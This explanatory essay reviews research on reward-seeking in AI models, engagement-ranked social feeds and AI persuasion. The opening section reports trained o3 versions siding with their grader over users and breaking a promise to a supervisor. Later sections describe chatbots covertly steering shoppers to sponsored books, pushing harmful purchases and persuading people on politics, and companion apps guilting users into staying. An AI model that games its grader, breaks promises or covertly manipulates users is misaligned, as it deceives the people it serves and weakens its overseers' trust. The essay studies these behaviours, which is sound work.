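Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the second ability in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what users and developers want, or to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers had to separate them.

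The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies did what they had learned the grader wanted, their beliefs about the grader were driving their behaviour. The first tests used trivial coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better in itself.

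The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, though the increase was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others. When the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, behaviour changed much less over the run.

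Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often two of the saved versions broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but broke it far more often when it had learned the opposite, so training didn't simply make the model less honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives a simpler example. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray note suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model answered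 4.

Training a model to cheat on coding tests also made it more responsive to what it believed the grader preferred. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, these beliefs changed how often the model made one coding choice by 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, the effect grew only from 2 to 15 points.

If this tendency carries over to chatbots trained on user approval, users would be the graders. A model might then choose between honest advice and flattery based on which one each user seems likely to reward. It would also tend to do well in safety tests that it recognized as tests. Højmark and colleagues did not measure either behavior in consumer chatbots. They limit their conclusions to the coding and honesty tasks they tested, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release.

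## What recommender systems show about engagement and users' interests

The experiments on training chatbots with user feedback relied mostly on simulated users, while recommender systems have had billions of real users for years. Researchers can compare what those users do with what they say they want, and the two often differ.

### How a feed ranks posts

Early recommenders asked people for ratings, such as Netflix's star ratings. But Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to signals such as clicks and purchases. Today's feeds predict how likely a user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each available post. They combine these predictions into one score and put the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying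 to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

Suppose a feed gives 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. A user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's baby photo and a 2% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an insulting political post and an 8% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The feed ranks the political post above the photo, even if every reply to it would be angry.

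Ranking by engagement assumes that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. A click is weak evidence of what people prefer because they click before they know what they will get. Watching a video to the end is better evidence, but people sometimes regret watching videos they finished.

### When impulses and considered preferences differ

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by looking at empty bowls.

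Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item in the feed, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

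The considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes W. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered side also decides whether to open the app. It foresees the wasted time, so the user stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows four kinds of content when v is 2 and W is 1.

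| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Either of the two middle options lengthens sessions from five items to nine, but users gain 4 under one and lose 4 under the other. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions grow to ten items and then drop suddenly to zero as the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

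Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The user's net benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. The longest sessions have more than 14 items, and the user again gains nothing from them.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and harms them only because it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness. A platform that cared only about advertising revenue would have even less reason to stop harming them.

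The airline customer with the voucher was deceived, but the user of the moreish feed knows that they will waste time and opens the app anyway, because a net benefit of 1 is better than nothing. Every user has found out and none leaves, so x, the chance of finding out and leaving in the no-exploitation condition, is zero. The threat of leaving only stops the platform from making the app worse than the alternative. If the alternative gets worse, the platform can make the app worse too. With W at 0.5 instead of 1, it could stretch sessions to 20 items before the user stayed away.

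### Products that look good for a while

Users in that model know how much they benefit from the feed. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) study users who have to find out. A platform offers a user one of n products at a time. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the user can learn which only by using it. Good products never disappoint, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem fine at first. The paper's examples include mobile games that offer attractive graphics and early wins before they start selling extras.

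Gloss ends at rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average, which is about two weeks if ρ is 2 per month and ten months if ρ is 0.1 per month. After it ends, signs of poor quality arrive at rate γ, and a single sign reveals that the product is bad.

Each day without a bad sign makes the user more confident in the product. The platform charges what the user currently believes the product is worth, so if the user thinks it has a 50% chance of being good, the price is 0.50. Users know that some bad products are glossy and allow for it. If the platform knows no more than they do, they get what they pay for on average. In that case, the platform offers the product users rate highest until a bad sign appears, then moves on to the next.

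Data from similar users change this by showing the platform which products are glossy at the start. Users don't realize the platform has this information, and the data don't directly show which products are good.

Suppose a platform has two products, and users believe that each has a 50% chance of being good and that half of all bad products are glossy. The platform's data show that the first product is glossy, and therefore bad. The second isn't glossy, which raises its chance of being good to two thirds. The table shows the two extreme cases, where gloss never ends and where it ends immediately. The figures are totals over time on a scale where permanent use of a good product is worth 1, and they assume that γ equals both sides' discount rate.

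| Case | Product offered first | Platform's profit | User's net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gloss never ends | Glossy | 0.575 | −0.575 |
| Gloss never ends | Not glossy | 0.571 | 0.096 |
| Gloss ends immediately | Glossy | 0.589 | −0.256 |
| Gloss ends immediately | Not glossy | 0.616 | 0.051 |

When gloss ends immediately, the glossy product soon disappoints and its price falls to zero. The platform earns more by starting with the better product, which also benefits the user. When gloss never ends, the glossy product is safer for the platform because it will never produce a bad sign, while the better product might. The platform then sells the user a worthless product at a price that rises from 0.50 towards 0.67. This increases the platform's profit by less than 1% and turns the user's small gain into a large loss.

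Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The platform's data make users better off on average if ρ is large enough and worse off if ρ is small enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so a company whose profits rise after it buys better data can't conclude that it is serving people better.

A wider selection can add to the harm. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy. A platform with two products therefore has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues show that adding products makes users worse off when gloss lasts long enough, users start with similar opinions of all the products, and the selection is already large enough.

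All of this depends on users being naive, in that they learn correctly from their own experience but never ask why the platform offered them one product and not another. If they did ask, they could treat any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its data to manipulate them or to help them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this naivety realistic because most people don't understand what platforms can infer, though they leave open whether it would last after years of experience. The low scores for spotting sponsored products in the chatbot experiment fit their view.

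Users in the model also can't warn each other. Reviews written after the gloss had worn off would help newcomers in much the same way as a higher ρ, but users reviewing in their first week would praise the glossy products.

### What users say about a ranked feed

Neither theory shows how far real feeds depart from what people want. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

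On average, people rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the recent political tweets. Authors expressed much more anger in the algorithm's political tweets (0.75 SD), and readers felt angrier after reading them (0.37 SD). The tweets the algorithm chose also made people feel worse about their political opponents.

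Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Yet people liked the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the recent ones. They liked its tweets as a whole at least as much as the recent ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement ranking serves only people's impulses. Readers also felt a little happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

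Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier and less angry than those in the ranked feed. It also contained less partisan hostility, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed, so a feed can follow people's stated wishes and still be bad for politics.

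The study compared the feeds at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking algorithm may also have influenced which accounts people followed, and therefore what appeared in the comparison feed.

### Time that people would rather not spend

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a field experiment that tested whether people would act on their stated wishes, which a survey can't show. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their phone use with a custom app. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which they group as social media.

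The experiment separated two parts of addiction. One is habit, where using something today makes people use it more tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, where people plan to cut down and then don't. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

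To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Someone happy with their use would have no reason to pay for a tool that blocks it.

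Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use social media an average of 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for another 13%, who would rank among the service's best customers by engagement.

Even so, the harm per person was modest. The researchers put the cost of excess use at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform provides Americans with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits, after subtracting what users pay. People can therefore overuse a platform and still benefit from it overall. Among people who were paid to cut down, well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations,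 mainly because they could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, depression and anxiety were too small to detect.

The experiment took place during the pandemic and before short videos dominated many feeds. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so a limit that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

### Using an app and wishing it didn't exist

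Self-control problems make it hard for people to cut down their use. A different problem arises when a group could easily leave together but each member would lose out by leaving alone. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem among more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else kept using it. They then repeated the question, but told students that the other participants at the university would also be asked to switch it off, and that some would. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at the university to switch it off together. Some choices could lead to real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

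In the table, a positive figure is the average payment students would need, and a negative figure is the average amount they would pay.

| Who switches off the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student (users' answers) | $55 | $47 |
| The student and some others (users' answers) | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at the university (users' answers) | −$24 | −$6 |
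| All participants at the university (answers of users and non-users) | −$43 | −$9 |

The $55 in the first row overstates what TikTok is worth to a typical user, because it also reflects the wish not to be the only one left out. Among students who used an app but wanted everybody to switch it off, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. It was the main reason for 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram. Non-users wanted the apps gone even more, and 83% of those who didn't use TikTok would pay something to switch it off for everybody.

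The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where only 46% of users placed a negative value on the app, so the average of −$6 doesn't describe the typical user. Even for TikTok, 60% of users would pay for everybody to switch it off for four weeks, but only 33% said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted to take a month off with their friends rather than lose TikTok for good. College students may also care more about missing out than older users do.

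Most students in the trap can't punish the platform by leaving. A student who quits TikTok alone loses something worth $55, while the company loses one user out of a very large number. If the whole campus quit, the average user would be better off and the company would notice, but no student can arrange that. Departures make the app less valuable to those who remain, which could lead more people to leave, but in the experiment the value fell only from $55 to $39. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports research from the University of New South Wales that reaches a similar conclusion, that platforms can keep people without addicting them as long as leaving is worse than staying.

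This changes what the no-exploitation condition implies about a popular service. Even if a platform treats its users badly and they all know it, x could still be close to zero. Chatbot users are less likely to be kept on a service in this way, because they don't lose touch with their friends when they stop using it.

### Experiments that change the ranking

If engagement ranking harms people, changing it should help them. Field experiments have found less improvement than critics might expect.

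Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample had 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being or on hostility between the parties.

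The algorithm did change some political opinions. People who switched to it moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD, while people who switched away from it didn't move back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching it off. That could also help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. A user who turns off an algorithm to punish it therefore remains partly under its influence, through the accounts they still follow.

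Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives besides a chronological feed on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking favoured compassionate and thoughtful posts, a second did the same and also pushed down insults and outrage, and a third added news from credible sources. The fourth replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth replaced them with posts that challenged political stereotypes.

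Together, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In an earlier experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the gap shrank by 2.1 points after ten days. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Their participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

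The effect on use is more encouraging. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The rise on X suggests that its own ranking was not maximizing time spent, since outside researchers increased it with rankings designed for something else. Platforms may therefore be able to improve their feeds in some respects with little or no loss of use. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the effects of a full change could be larger.

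### Whether long-term retention is a better score

People who have worked at platforms often object that companies don't simply maximize clicks. In Lawfare, a group with two decades of experience working in and studying large platforms argues that, to last, a company must also provide healthy and enjoyable connections. They know the industry from the inside and may be sympathetic to it, but other evidence supports part of their case.

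Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that experiments consistently find substantially higher long-run retention with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. This counts in favour of engagement ranking, because people who felt cheated might leave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) presents the conclusions of a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven major platforms. The participants believe that companies could make much more use of non-engagement signals, and that doing so would benefit both platforms and society. For example, asking users what they want to see can raise retention further. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, which makes them harder to use at scale.

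In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, retention is a better guide than session length because the user's considered side decides whether to open the app. The two feeds described earlier both produced sessions of nine items, but one had a net benefit of 9 and the other, the moreish feed, had a net benefit of 1. If W, the value of the user's time, rises slightly from 1 to 1.2, the user of the moreish feed quits, while the other user still gains 7.2 and stays. A company that looked only at session length would miss the difference until then, but one that tracked retention across many users, some busier than others, could see it much earlier.

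Retention is a less useful measure of users' interests when habit or friends bring people back. People whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use social media less were still using it less six weeks later, which suggests that some of their earlier visits had been habit. A student who would pay to be rid of TikTok but still opens it every day looks like a loyal user in the company's figures. Bursztyn and colleagues could distinguish such students from loyal users only because they asked. Among all their participants, 57% said they would prefer a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram, but only 5% said the same of a maps app.

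## Whether people notice that an AI is steering them

People often know when they spend too long on a feed. Steering by a chatbot is harder to spot, and users who never find out can't punish the provider.

In the earlier example, where exploitation raised the profit from a user by half and δ was 0.9, the provider stayed honest only if x, the chance per period that an exploited user finds out and leaves, was at least 5.6%. If only 5% of exploited users notice in each period, exploitation is more profitable than honesty even if everyone who notices leaves, unless they cause others to leave or the provider faces a penalty.

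### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured noticing in two experiments in early 2026, which they describe in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly picked one in five of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

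- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first.
- **Placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot did the same, but participants saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
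- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

Participants then said whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. They also chose whether to swap their book for $1, and chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

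| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b), and the results didn't differ significantly between models.

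The detection score reflects both whether people noticed any bias and whether they named the right books. Most people reported no bias. In the persuasion version, only 22.3% reported any, but those who did were right about 80.1% of the books they named. When the persuasion was concealed, 14.6% reported bias, and they were right about 68.0%. Search users who reported bias were right only 24.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Judging by the scores, about 12% of all search users reported bias, so concealed persuasion aroused only slightly more suspicion than an ordinary search page.

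The chatbots' methods help explain why so few people noticed. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were the ways they played down the unsponsored ones, such as adding caveats or giving flat descriptions that made them unappealing. They rarely made outright false claims. To notice the slant, a shopper would have to know how the chatbot would have described the unsponsored books without its instructions. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the experiment can't prove that these tactics caused the choices.

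Hiding the persuasion also made it weaker. Compared with placement alone, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and the detection score by 14 points. Concealed persuasion raised sponsored choices by 14 percentage points and the detection score by 6 points. In both cases, sponsored choices rose by about 2.4 points for each point of detection. If profit rises with sponsored choices and a fixed share of customers who detect the steering leave, concealment reduces the gain from sponsored choices and the loss from departing customers by about the same proportion. Concealment would still help a provider that mainly feared a scandal or a regulator.

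Most people who kept their book stood by it after learning about the sponsorship. Between 30% and 39% of participants had kept it at first, with no significant difference between versions. That share then fell by 5 points, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most participants had preferred the dollar from the start, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so the result is little evidence about the majority. The sponsored books were also chosen at random and were no worse on average than the rest. The experiment shows that chatbots can steer people without their noticing, but it doesn't show that the people they steered were worse off.

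### Harmful advice that seems helpful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 participants consider either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three clearly harmful ones. One harmful purchase had a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

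Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the model tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics such as guilt, charm and urgency. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option and what they thought of the model.

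| Problem and outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: found the model helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: found the model helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
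| Emotional problems: mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral model and 62.3% for the hidden goal, but the gap is large either way. Most people who talked to a manipulative model still found it helpful. Nobody asked them about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. The tactics didn't make the model more harmful, but in the purchase problems they seem to have made its hidden motive easier to notice. With about 39 people in each group, that difference reflects just a handful of participants. The problems were also hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money.

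In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A user who watches for guilt trips and false urgency may therefore miss effective steering that uses neither. The finding comes from nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, which covered public policy, finance and health and included decisions with real money.

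A friendly style can make people less critical even when the model has no hidden goal. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI assistant a health question. The assistant gave each person a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational, apparently because it seemed less like a machine.

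Some participants could also click a button to check the answer. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a small warning icon wasn't enough, and that only people who clicked the button trusted the assistant less. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so, far more than the 11% of careful users who kept providers safe in Bashir and colleagues' model. But the researchers had told participants that they were helping to test a new assistant, which may have encouraged them to check, and real services rarely make checking this easy.

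### Political persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A nine-minute conversation with the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinions.

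The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When told to rely on facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Few people would check 25 claims after a short chat, and a reply full of facts looks like a good answer rather than an attempt to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point to the persuasive effect, which suggests that, in politics at least, a model gains little from knowing who it is talking to.

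In all of these experiments, people held a political conversation because researchers had asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

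The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the stealth group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. Even among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion.

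Some users in the stealth group noticed something. They rated their chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. The open conversation raised suspicion of persuasion by 1.55 SD compared with a chat about autumn. This was about twelve times the increase from stealth, while the open conversation was about ten times as persuasive. In the bookshop too, detection fell roughly in proportion to persuasion.

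The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the service or continue using it (both by 0.11 SD), though its trust in the service and its actual use didn't change. The steady use is weak evidence of loyalty, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

These results are reassuring about covert political influence, but less so about commerce. Few people raise basic income with a chatbot, whereas everyone who asks a shopping assistant for advice gives it a chance to sell something. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert instructions can therefore have a larger effect when the subject is certain to come up.

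### Labels and warnings

Regulators often respond to hidden advertising by requiring a label. In the bookshop, labels and a warning raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That drop could be due to chance, though the margins of error also allow for a true reduction of up to about 12 points. If the measured drop is accurate, disclosure removed about a sixth of the increase in sponsored choices that persuasion had added beyond the effect of placement.

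A different warning worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. These participants then talked with a model that argued against their political views. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for didn't significantly improve the protection.

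Salvi and colleagues suggest that their labels identified the sponsored books but didn't help people recognize the chatbot's sales talk as persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's warning described the persuasion itself, which may be why it worked better. But a book choice also differs from a political opinion, since someone with no strong preference has little reason to resist a recommendation. Testing both kinds of warning in the same shop could separate these explanations.

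Just telling people that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 94.6% of people who saw an AI label on a political message believed the label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. People can know that an AI wrote something without knowing whether its advice is one-sided.

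Warnings may also fail when people help write the text that persuades them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them before or after the task didn't reduce the effect. Most didn't notice the bias, and The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The suggestions had more influence than the same material presented as ordinary text, possibly because people came to see the views they had typed as their own.

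Suspicion can also make people reject good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. An earlier version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), reports that reading this reduced the shift in their beliefs towards the economists' view by 28%. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning didn't significantly lower trust in AI generally. But they tested it only with models that were trying to change people's minds, so it may also weaken the effect of honest advice.

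### Whether users learn over time

Apart from the eight-week study, most of these experiments measured noticing after a single session. How many people would notice over many sessions depends on whether noticing is a matter of chance or varies from person to person. If every shopper has a 17.9% chance of noticing on each trip, independent of earlier trips, 86% would notice at least once in ten trips. With concealed persuasion and a 9.5% chance, 63% would. But if the same 17.9% of shoppers notice every time and the rest never do, the figure stays at 17.9% however often people shop. A single session can't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to a provider that hopes to keep its customers for years.

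Experience could also make people less watchful, especially if bad products seem fine at first, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. But news stories about hidden promotion could alert even people who had never noticed it themselves.

The experiments also don't show how often real services steer their users, because the researchers wrote the instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* cites a test in which most of 23 leading models, when their instructions gently encouraged it, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. This shows that many models would steer customers if a business told them to, but not how many businesses give such instructions.

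### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends or partners, provide some evidence about services already on the market. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional tactics to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint at something interesting. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies. The audit can't show whether the companies intended this or the models picked it up in training.

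The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
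| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

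People stayed because the hint made them curious or because the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered politely, as they might answer a person.

The pleas and the pretended restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app. The hint kept people longest, yet they were no more inclined to quit than after a neutral farewell, even though they rated the hint as significantly more manipulative. These are stated intentions about a fictional app, so real users might react differently after hearing the same hint every evening. But if they do react this way, an app trained to maximize time spent would learn to use the hint and keep using it, because noticing the manipulation would do little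 to make users leave.

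## Whether users punish or reward a service that exploits them

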